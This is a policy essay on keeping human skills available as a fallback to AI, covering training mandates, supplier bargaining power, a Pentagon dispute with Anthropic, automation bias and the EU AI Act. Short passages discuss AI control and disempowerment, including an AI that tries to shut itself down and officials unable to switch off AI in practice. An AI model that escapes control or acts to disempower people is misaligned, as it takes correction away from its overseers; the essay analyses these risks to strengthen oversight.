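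The committee also found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo and made extensive efforts to cut costs, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. A manufacturer that has promised customers they won't need training has a strong reason to persuade the regulator that they don't need it. An AI company that sold its product by promising a smaller, less skilled workforce would have a similar incentive.

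### Why this is harder between states

The FAA can impose one rule on all US airlines. No authority can do that for the whole world, though aviation comes fairly close through cooperation between regulators. According to the FAA, it combined its work on training pilots to recover from upsets with that of EASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and ICAO sponsored seven meetings in 2012. The United States later brought its simulator standards partly into line with international ones, at an estimated cost of $6.9 million.

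Manual-skill requirements are easier to enforce across borders in aviation than in most uses of AI. Airlines fly into each other's countries, so a government can turn away an airline if it considers the pilots badly trained. An insurer's claims handlers don't cross the border, and a foreign regulator can't easily check whether they could process claims by hand. If one country required the insurer to process a tenth of its claims manually, the insurer could move the work abroad instead of hiring 40% more staff.

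States have more reason than firms to preserve manual skills, because a country whose water or electricity workers lose them will suffer most of the harm itself, whereas a firm can leave much of it to others. International competition should therefore weaken competence mandates less for domestic infrastructure than for services that companies can move abroad. Mandates are harder to sustain in armed forces, because a government that fears a faster rival may not accept slower work in peacetime to keep a manual fallback for war.

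For traded services, a country could apply its rule to any company that serves its residents, wherever the company's staff work. That would protect careful domestic firms in their home market, but not abroad.

### How the pressure returns

A rule that applies to all firms also gives them a shared reason to lobby against it, because they see its cost in their accounts every year but can't see the disaster it prevents.

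Congress ordered the rail training rule in 2008, and the Federal Railroad Administration published it in 2014, then delayed it in 2017 and again in 2018. Two trade associations asked for further delays and other changes in 2019, and most of the smaller firms got more time in 2020. The agency's *Training, Qualification, and Oversight for Safety-Related Railroad Employees* (2026) gave small firms another year to meet the requirement for refresher training, moving the deadline to the end of 2026, which is 18 years after Congress acted. The latest delay saves an estimated $1.1 million, a tiny fraction of the whole rule's cost.

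The 2026 amendments also let employees who pass a test on a subject skip refresher training on it, which the agency's 2022 proposal would have prohibited. The associations had argued that only about 2% of workers on short-line and regional railroads fail their existing operational tests, so retraining everyone was wasteful. The agency agreed in part, but it refused to accept those tests as a substitute because they may miss some of an employee's critical duties.

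This change doesn't necessarily weaken the requirement, because passing a demanding test is better evidence of skill than attending a course. But an easy test would exempt nearly everyone, and the employers who gain from easy tests also run the training programmes.

Regulators sometimes grant exemptions openly. The FAA (2014) confirmed that its rule on pilots' rest would not cover cargo airlines, because including them would cost about $452 million and bring benefits of only $3 million to $10 million. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected that Congress had asked for a rule based on the science of fatigue and that cost should not be considered, as AVweb's *FAA Affirms Cargo Airlines Exempt From Safety Rule* reports. The rule concerns fatigue, but the same cost argument could be made against a competence mandate. Cargo aircraft carry few people, so the calculation assigns a smaller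 loss to a crash. The first exemptions from a competence mandate would probably also go to work where the measured loss is small.

Token practice is harder to notice. The FAA estimated how long the 2013 exercises would take by timing two of its own pilots, both current on the Airbus A330, in a simulator. Airlines and the pilots' union had already complained that the times in an earlier proposal were too short. An airline that schedules only the FAA's 30 to 45 minutes can meet the requirement, but a pilot who struggles with a stall will have little time to try again.

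### Paying for backup automation instead

Instead of paying to maintain human skill, a firm could buy a second automated system. This backup can take over within seconds and stays capable without regular practice, so no patient has to get a worse examination to keep it ready. As AI improves, the loss in quality grows for each case a person handles without it, and people can replace a smaller share of what the AI does. The backup can improve along with the main system, so on this argument a competence mandate becomes worse value every year.

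In comments on the FAA's 2011 proposal for the pilot training rule, airlines argued that terrain warnings, better navigation and other safety measures had already reduced accidents, and that the FAA had given these measures too little credit. The FAA replied that serious accidents still happened. The Federal Railroad Administration did allow for automatic train-stopping technology when it calculated that railroad training would pay for itself by preventing 4.59% of the remaining accidents. If other technology had halved the cost of those accidents, the training would have had to prevent about 9% of them.

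In the hospital example, suppose a backup system would avoid 90% of the $20 million loss. People could then save only half of the remaining $2 million, and the break-even risk for keeping their skills would rise from 2.5% to 25% a year. Few organisations face a serious AI failure as often as once every four years, so most should buy the backup and stop maintaining the skill.

That result depends on the backup working when the main system fails. If the backup also fails in half of those cases, and prevents the whole loss in the rest, each main-system failure still causes an average loss of $10 million. The break-even risk for human skill is then 5%. Air France 447 had more than one airspeed probe, but ice crystals blocked them together. Two AI models could also fail together if they share a data centre, or if they make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. If they disagree,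 someone also has to work out which one is right.

Backup automation is therefore probably the better choice where engineers understand the likely failures and can show that the main and backup systems don't share them. The NRC's lighter licensing for advanced reactors follows similar reasoning. Retaining human skill is easier to justify where one event could disable both systems, or where nobody can list the likely failures with confidence. A firm that wants to replace its trained staff with a backup should have to show that the backup runs without the main system's supplier, network and data, and should have to switch over to it regularly to prove that it works.

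## Human capability as bargaining power over AI systems and their suppliers

People who can work without an AI system benefit from that ability even if the AI never fails, because they can refuse its supplier's terms or switch it off and still do their work. A government may have the legal right to switch off the AI that pays its pensions, but that right is of little use if pensioners would then go unpaid for months.

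The 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that officials can keep the legal authority to stop an AI but find it harder to use because they have no workable alternative. Retaining human expertise makes it easier to stop the AI.

The AI could also stop by itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) examines AI that tries to shut itself down. People might depend on such an AI for years, possibly for their survival, before it found a way to shut down. The danger is smaller if the shutdown takes a long time or does its damage slowly, presumably because people would have time to prepare.

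### What an outside option is worth

An outside option is what someone would get by ending a negotiation and taking their best alternative. Suppose an agency's service is worth 100 a year with AI. Without the AI, staff who have kept their skills could provide a service worth 60, and staff who have lost them could provide one worth 10.

The agency therefore loses 40 without the AI if it has kept the skills, and 90 if it hasn't. That loss is the most a supplier can demand, because the agency would be better off leaving than giving up more. The supplier could demand money or something else the agency values, such as access to its data.

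The two sides will probably settle on less than the maximum. A simple prediction is that they split the gain from using the AI equally. The skilled agency would then pay 20 and keep 80, while the unskilled one would pay 45 and keep 55. The skills would therefore lower the agency's payment by 25 a year.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argue that economists often apply this method naively. They predict that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless the bargainer would really take it, and their experiment supported this. If neither side gains anything until they agree, and both are equally patient, they split the full 100 evenly, and the agency keeps 50 whether its outside option is 10 or 45. An agency that could get 60 alone would refuse 50, so the supplier has to leave it 60, and on this account the skills are worth only the extra 10 a year.

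Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, put the same idea into a formula for a seller with two possible buyers. The price is max(h/2, l), where h is the item's value to the buyer who values it more and l is its value to the other. They also show that a wide range of other prices is possible, so the formula is only a guide.

The prediction that fits the agency depends on when its staff can start working by hand. If the agency has to recall retired staff and rebuild its software first, it will do so only after giving up on the supplier, and the skills are an outside option in Binmore's sense. If staff can work by hand while the talks continue, the agency receives 60 in the meantime and only 40 is left to split. The same skills give an agency more bargaining power if it can switch to manual work quickly and keep it up, because a supplier can wait out an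 agency that can last only a week.

| Value with AI | Value without AI | Most the supplier can demand | Agency keeps, if staff can work by hand only after talks end | Agency keeps, if staff can work by hand during talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 55 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 500 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 500 | 530 |

### What happens as the AI improves

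Now suppose the AI improves until the service is worth 1,000. The staff are no better than before, so the fallback is still worth 60, but losing the AI would now reduce the service's value by 940.

The skills still guarantee the agency at least 60, which it can get without the supplier, but they matter much less in the negotiation. If staff can work by hand during the talks, the skills still improve the agency's deal by 25, but that is now 2.5% of the service's value, down from a quarter. If staff can't, the skills stop affecting the deal once the service is worth more than 120 with AI, because an even split then already gives the agency more than 60.

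A rival AI supplier is a more durable source of bargaining power, because its product can improve too. If a rival's AI would make the service worth 800, the first supplier can charge at most 200 more than the rival does. But competition doesn't help if all the suppliers insist on the same condition, or if the agency has reason to distrust all the available AI systems.

### Whether anyone would really switch it off

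Retained skill also affects how much suspicion would justify a shutdown. Suppose officials think the agency's AI might cause harm worth 2,000, and that switching it off for a year would prevent it. The shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of harm times 2,000 exceeds the value of the lost service.

When the AI-assisted service is worth 100, skilled staff lower the probability of harm needed to justify a shutdown from 4.5% to 2%. When it is worth 1,000, they lower it only from 49.5% to 47%, so officials who thought the AI had a 40% chance of causing the harm would still have reason to leave it on. A better AI might also be able to do more harm, which would make a shutdown easier to justify, but the staff's skills would still make little difference to the decision.

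A short shutdown is much easier to justify. Going without the AI costs 940 a year, so a week costs about 18. That is worth paying if the probability of harm is about 1% and a week is long enough to find and fix the problem.

These figures assume that officials act in the public interest. In practice, an agency head who switches off the AI gets blamed when the service drops from 100 to 60, and gets little credit for preventing a disaster. The staff's skills won't deter a supplier who expects the agency head to give in. Game Theory 101, an educational site, notes that people often fail to use their outside options to gain leverage.

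Regular shutdowns could make an agency's threat to stop using its AI more believable. An agency that switches off its AI for a day every few months shows the supplier that it can manage without the system and that its managers are willing to order a shutdown. But if the day goes disastrously, the supplier will see how dependent the agency is.

### A user and its supplier

When an organisation buys AI from a supplier, its staff have the skill to do the work manually. Managers decide whether to use that skill, and they may want something different from their staff. Claims handlers at an insurer might happily go back to manual work, while their managers would rather accept the supplier's price increase than explain a backlog to customers.

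Contracts and control of data can also stop managers from using the skill. If the insurer has promised to pay for the AI for five years, working by hand saves it no money. If the supplier holds the only usable copy of the claims records, the handlers can't start work. A regulator who wants a competence mandate to protect users from their suppliers would therefore have to check contracts and access to data as well as test skills. Firms have little reason to provide this protection themselves, because they bear only part of the loss when an AI fails.

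### A state and a firm: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense spent much of 2026 trying to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Until early that year, Claude was the only AI model authorised for the department's classified work, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

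After a US raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a military software contractor, whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. He told the *All-In* podcast that leaders had realised they depended on one provider "without another alternative".

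Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on terms. Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, PBS reported, but gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already relied on it. The military then used Claude in its attack on Iran despite the ban, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

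The government had the formal authority to stop using Claude, but it couldn't do so quickly. One contractor's chief executive told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with tools like Microsoft Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Scientific American points out that each AI model fails in its own way, so operators also had to get used to different mistakes.

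Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after its deadline, according to the Spanish news report *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026).

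Human skill seems to have played only a small part in this. Excel helped with some tasks, but the Pentagon's main alternative to Anthropic was AI from OpenAI, xAI and Google. That gave it independence from Anthropic without reducing its dependence on AI. At least one official encouraged more dependence, and told Vincent that staff could not bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. This rule, meant to make people learn to use AI, is the opposite of a practice share.

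States also have powers that ordinary customers lack. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which threatened the company's own outside option, its other customers. A federal judge blocked the order in August. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

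In September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to exclude Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Excluding a company that sets such limits removes one source of that risk, but any supplier's model can fail, so the Pentagon would still need people who could do the work without it.

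In this relationship, the people with the skills are spread across the armed forces and their contractors, and political leaders decide whether to use them. Palantir, for example, had to rebuild parts of its targeting software to remove Claude. The staff who were slow to comply also showed that people who carry out an order have some power over it, regardless of the law.

### People and institutions run by AI

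Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, people could lose their influence even if no AI rebels and nobody plans a takeover.

People can influence institutions through explicit control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and through the less visible pressure that comes from being needed. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. One that needs a large, motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders or let the government fall.

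AI could weaken each of these pressures. The state could tax AI profits instead of wages and use machines for surveillance and policing. Unions would lose leverage once employers could use AI instead of workers. People might still vote, but the officials they elected would rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper advocating a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. The comparison works better for political influence, since an oil-rich state can treat its citizens generously and still give them little say.

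A competence mandate addresses only part of this problem, because it keeps people able to do the work but doesn't make employers depend on them. Suppose AI does all of a tax office's work and the former staff pass a skills test every year. The government could go back to using them if it had a dispute with the AI's supplier, but they couldn't pressure the government by striking. Keeping some tasks for people would preserve a little of their bargaining power, though a strike affecting 10% of the work is much easier to ignore than one affecting all of it.

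A mandate could do more to counter what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take over the task, even before it can. A requirement to keep people trained would give them a reason to keep investing.

However, Kulveit's group expects limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that accept the sacrifice may lose power to those that don't. They discuss limits such as required human oversight, but the argument also applies to competence mandates that reserve real work for people.

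### What critics say

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers these scenarios about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. It also argues that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, who are often selfish and incompetent.

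The tenfold figure is a guess, but the argument about better decisions is serious, and it counts against limits that keep people in charge of work they do badly. Waiting for problems to emerge is riskier with skills, because a legislature can pass a tax in a few months, but it can take years to train people in a skill that nobody has practised for a generation.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Retired people are an encouraging example. They have little work to withhold, but democracies often treat them well because they vote and own property. But these rights depend on the officials, judges and police officers who carry out the law, most of whom expect to retire too. Kulveit's group asks whether the same rights would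 hold up if AI did those jobs, which no state has tested.

People might also gain leverage from their information, not just their work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people pool their information and bargain over it together. Doctors could, for example, negotiate over records of their diagnoses, which AI companies want for training. Their leverage would last only as long as AI could still learn from those records.

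### Skilled groups with interests of their own

If a government depends on a small group for its fallback, that group gains power over the government. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. He could dismiss them because supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept many flights operating. If the strikers had been the only people able to direct air traffic, he would have had to negotiate.

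*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) takes a more favourable view of organised workers, arguing that unions negotiating over AI at work represent the people and that government agencies should not override the results. That seems too generous, because a radiologists' union represents its members, and patients may want cheaper scans. The American College of Radiology's model law would reserve imaging AI for suitably trained physicians, which would protect radiologists' jobs and may also protect patients.

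*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people, states, companies and AI, argues that hiring and monitoring software is changing jobs faster than workers can organise. A mandate won't give much leverage to people whose employer can replace them one at a time.

A government can reduce the risk of a skilled group exploiting its position by spreading the skill among several groups, such as public employees, private firms and a trained reserve, and by settling in advance who may order a reversion. Both measures also weaken the power to refuse that Kulveit's group values in soldiers and police officers, because the government can then replace people who refuse bad orders.

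### Doing a task and governing a system

A caseworker who can decide a benefit claim by hand doesn't necessarily know how to govern an AI that decides a million of them. Governing it means setting its goals, limiting what it may do and noticing patterns that no single claim would reveal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what a human reviewer needs for real control: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. The caseworker's skill helps them assess the evidence, but it doesn't give them the time, the authority or a way to change the outcome.

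Not everyone who governs a system needs to be able to do its work. Few legislators can fly a plane, but they can regulate airlines because they can consult pilots and engineers who don't work for the manufacturer. If the only people who still understood benefit claims worked for the supplier of the AI that decides them, legislators would have to ask the supplier whether its own product was making good decisions.

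## Required competence compared with required human decisions

Governments that want people to stay in charge of AI have mostly required human decisions rather than human competence. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed officials' discretion to override the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies requires.

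### How approval becomes a formality

Rules against "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because almost any human involvement takes a decision outside them. But even a sincere reviewer can run out of time. Someone who has to approve 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. If the AI produces 5,000, the reviewer has under six seconds for each but can still sign them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and adds that repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex.

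Managers may not notice when a reviewer stops reading and approves everything. If the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, that reviewer is still right 99% of the time. As the AI improves, it gets harder to tell that reviewer from a careful one.

Automation bias affects even people who read the images themselves. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

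The experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often, which suggests that competence makes review better. They still got more than half of those cases wrong, so competence alone doesn't make review reliable. The figures may not carry over to a hospital, where no real product would be wrong 30% of the time and a mistake would harm a patient.

Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% and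 the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be because correct advice helped the other doctors. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its usual level.

Some failures of review have little to do with skill. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals in interviews and workshops often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer with those priorities might approve the same loans even after years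 of practice deciding without AI.

A regulator can't take a high override rate as proof that people are reviewing an AI's recommendations carefully or well. American judges often override risk scores, but Green cites evidence that they frequently do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

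There is also evidence in favour of people working with AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, and 76 of the 87 that compared people with and without AI reported positive results. But these comparisons mostly show that AI helps doctors. To show that doctors catch the AI's mistakes, a study has to compare the team with the AI alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that it was uncommon for a team to outperform both the clinician and the AI.

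Green also notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors, possibly because they had their own information about each call. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine say that oversight sometimes works and often fails, and they want the law to require tests of it. This view seems to fit the evidence better than rejecting human review entirely.

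### What a required decision still protects

Suppose a benefits agency's AI rejects a claim because the claimant missed a deadline while in hospital. A caseworker who has to make the decision can hear the claimant's explanation and allow the claim. Officials have this discretion partly because no rule foresees everyone's circumstances. Courts and journalists can also question a named official about the decision. But if the law requires only that caseworkers remain able to decide claims by hand, the AI may decide this one alone, and the claimant may never reach a person.

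Green replies that this can put the blame on the wrong person. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the human investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although the chief and the companies were responsible for the system being in use.

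Leaving the decision to a human can also become an excuse for using a tool that nobody fully trusts. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score predicting reoffending as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to show a judge a score that can't change the sentence, and this objection is hard to answer.

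These are good arguments against relying on a human's sign-off to catch errors. They are weaker arguments against giving people a hearing, because a caseworker who listens to a claimant needs authority and time more than the ability to outperform the AI. But the hearing has to come early enough. Twelve of the laws Green surveyed let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, which only helps those who know they can ask and are able to wait.

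### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's online text of the oversight clause, suppliers must provide these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
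- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". In context, this means competence to oversee the system rather than to do the task without it. If medical licensing law didn't require more, a hospital could comply by assigning staff who knew the software's weaknesses and could stop it, but couldn't read a scan themselves.

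Article 26 also requires organisations to suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. A hospital can do this safely only if it can manage without the system for a while, and neither article requires the hospital to keep that ability.

The articles also don't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by their face, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it. This is close to doing part of the task by hand. However, the law allows exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which probably cover much of the demand for such systems.

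*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans each person reviews in an hour. The paper also finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. Even if it were enforced, awareness may not help much, judging by the trained doctors in Pakistan.

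In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. The article had required suppliers and users of AI to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They now only have to "take measures to support" staff's AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is the burden on companies, particularly small ones. Even before the change, the article didn't require staff to be able to work without AI.

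The amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The articles will apply to uses such as hiring and lending from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

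Another new clause requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to assign competent overseers even if the supplier's duty to design for them became narrower.

### The two mandates on five tests

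| Test | Decision mandate | Competence mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider verify compliance? | Signatures are easy to check, attention is not | Yes, by testing people with the AI off |
| How does it become a formality? | Reviewers approve faster as volume grows | Tests get easier, or permitted tools creep back in |
| What happens to its cost as AI improves? | Reviews multiply, and overrides do more harm | Real practice costs more, but archived cases don't |
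| Does it restrain delegation day to day? | Yes, while the review is real | Very little |
| Can the organisation reverse delegation later? | Only if reviewers are skilled and numerous enough | Yes, if the rule covers staffing as well as skill |

An inspector can confirm in minutes that a doctor signed every report. To find out whether the doctor looked at the scans, the inspector has to, for example, plant errors or examine a sample of cases where doctor and AI agreed, a remedy listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, also treats human oversight as a control that needs its own validation. Competence is easier to verify than attention only if someone tests it, and once a regulator checks attention in these ways, a decision mandate takes about as much work to verify as a competence mandate.

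Both kinds of mandate weaken over time, but a larger workload alone can weaken a decision mandate without anyone changing the rule or even noticing. Regulators have also loosened competence mandates, as the NRC did when it left fixed shift quotas out of Part 53, but such changes go through a public process in which people can object. The greater danger to competence mandates is that examiners quietly make the tests easier.

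How much human review an AI system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Presumably the system that needed fewer reviews signalled its likely mistakes more reliably. If an organisation reviews only doubtful cases, its staff will get less practice as the AI improves.

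A growing gap between AI and people is a bigger problem for decision mandates than for competence mandates. Medical Economics reports that o3, an older OpenAI model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. With a gap that large, a doctor who overrules the AI will usually be wrong, and a law that requires doctors to decide gives them more chances to overrule it. Practising on real patients also becomes more harmful, but most practice under a competence mandate can move to archived cases or simulators, whereas a required decision always affects a real case.

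Decision mandates are better at restraining delegation day to day, because a reviewer can stop a particular wrong treatment, but competence mandates are better at keeping delegation reversible. Twenty people who approve 10,000 decisions a day couldn't make that many themselves, however carefully they review. Being able to take the work back also gives an organisation some leverage over its automation supplier.

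### A rule that ties delegation to proven capacity

A regulator could combine the two by letting an organisation delegate only as much as it has shown it can take back. The limit would be

D ≤ (R − H)/t

D is the number of cases a day that the AI handles without a person. R is how many minutes of work a day staff have shown they can do, to a fixed standard, with the AI off. H is how many minutes a day the rest of the workload would take without AI, and t is how many minutes a person needs for each delegated case. H matters because people who normally work with the AI's help will be slower when it fails.

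The organisation would require human decisions only for a short list of serious actions, such as starting cancer treatment or refusing a benefit. The people making them would also have to pass a test with planted errors, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, similarly requires reviewers to be able to do the task unaided, stay in practice and catch planted faults.

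Nobody seems to have tried such a rule. Its main attraction is that it gives managers who favour automation a reason to pay for skill, because a hospital has to train or hire people before it can automate more. Under an ordinary competence mandate, training is a cost that managers want to cut. Managers who want more automation also have a reason to want an easy test, so the examiner can't work for the hospital.

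### A hospital radiology department

Suppose a department receives 300 chest X-rays and 300 other scans a day. It wants the AI to report the X-rays on its own, while radiologists read the other scans with AI help. Twelve radiologists are on duty, and each has seven hours for reading, so together they have 5,040 minutes.

Twice a year, an outside examiner gives each radiologist a surprise test on archived scans with the AI off, and records accuracy and speed. The examiner then turns on an AI set up to make some mistakes and counts how many the radiologist catches. The test has to include junior staff. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of chest imaging, points to evidence that they gain the most from correct AI alerts and are the most susceptible to wrong ones.

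Once a quarter, the whole department also works for a day without AI. A doctor who isn't taking part sees the AI's results and steps in before a serious miss affects a patient. This tests whether the department can cope without the software.

Suppose all 12 radiologists pass, and without AI they need four minutes for an X-ray and 12 for each of the other scans. The other scans would take 3,600 minutes, leaving 1,440 minutes, enough for 360 X-rays. The AI may therefore report all 300 X-rays alone.

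If the hospital then cuts the team to ten, the total falls to 4,200 minutes. Only 600 are left after the other scans, so the AI may report 150 X-rays and radiologists have to read the rest. If the hospital keeps all 12 but starts taking 500 X-rays a day, the limit stays at 360. The limit rises if the hospital adds radiologists or they read faster, but not if the AI improves.

A radiologist who fails works under supervision until they pass, and doesn't count towards the limit. If three of the 12 fail, the remaining nine have 3,780 minutes. After they read the other scans, they have 180 minutes left, enough for 45 X-rays. The AI's permitted share therefore falls from 300 X-rays a day to 45.

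The nine could handle the extra reading because the AI would still help them. If it cuts the time to eight minutes for each of the other scans and three minutes for each X-ray, the 300 scans and 255 X-rays would take 3,165 minutes. The hospital would retrain the other three even without the threat of a fine.

If a quarter of the staff failed, delegation would therefore drop by 85%. That is a very sharp cut, especially as a short test will fail some good radiologists. The regulator could base the limit on the last two or three rounds of testing, and a sensible hospital would keep a margin.

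The regulator could also let some X-rays wait during an outage. If only a third are urgent, the hospital could delegate 135 X-rays a day with the same 180 minutes, and people would read 45 of them each day during an outage. The other 90 would be added to a queue each day, so this is only safe for short outages. The regulator should set the urgent share, because the hospital could delegate more by classing fewer X-rays as urgent.

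### Tasks that people could never do

Read literally, the rule bans AI from any task that people can't do at all, because R is then zero and so is the permitted delegation. A bank couldn't use AI to screen ten million payments a day. The rule would expose its customers to more fraud every day in order to guard against a failure that might never happen. This objection is serious, and it will apply to more tasks as AI improves.

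Some AI tasks add to a service without replacing anything. Suppose a hospital uses AI to check every chest scan for weak bones, which its radiologists never had time to do. If the AI fails, patients lose the extra check, but the hospital has no earlier work to take back. The rule should therefore limit what an organisation has given up, not everything its AI does. If the hospital later closes its bone clinic because the AI finds the cases, it should then have to show that it could reopen the clinic or send the patients elsewhere.

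In other cases, the regulator could accept a fallback that does less than the AI, such as a reduced service in which the bank's analysts check only the largest transfers, or it could accept an independent backup system. The risk is that it accepts a fallback so modest that the limit no longer restrains automation.

That still leaves tasks that people depend on, can't do themselves and can't safely stop, and that have no independent backup. Green's proposal suits these better than a ban. It would require agencies, before using an algorithm, to justify it in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after public review. A legislature could likewise allow delegation that nobody can reverse, but only by an open decision and for a limited time, after which the organisation would have to justify the delegation again. Organisations would ask for many such exemptions,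 and their case would be strongest where the AI was furthest ahead of people, which is also where taking the work back would be hardest.

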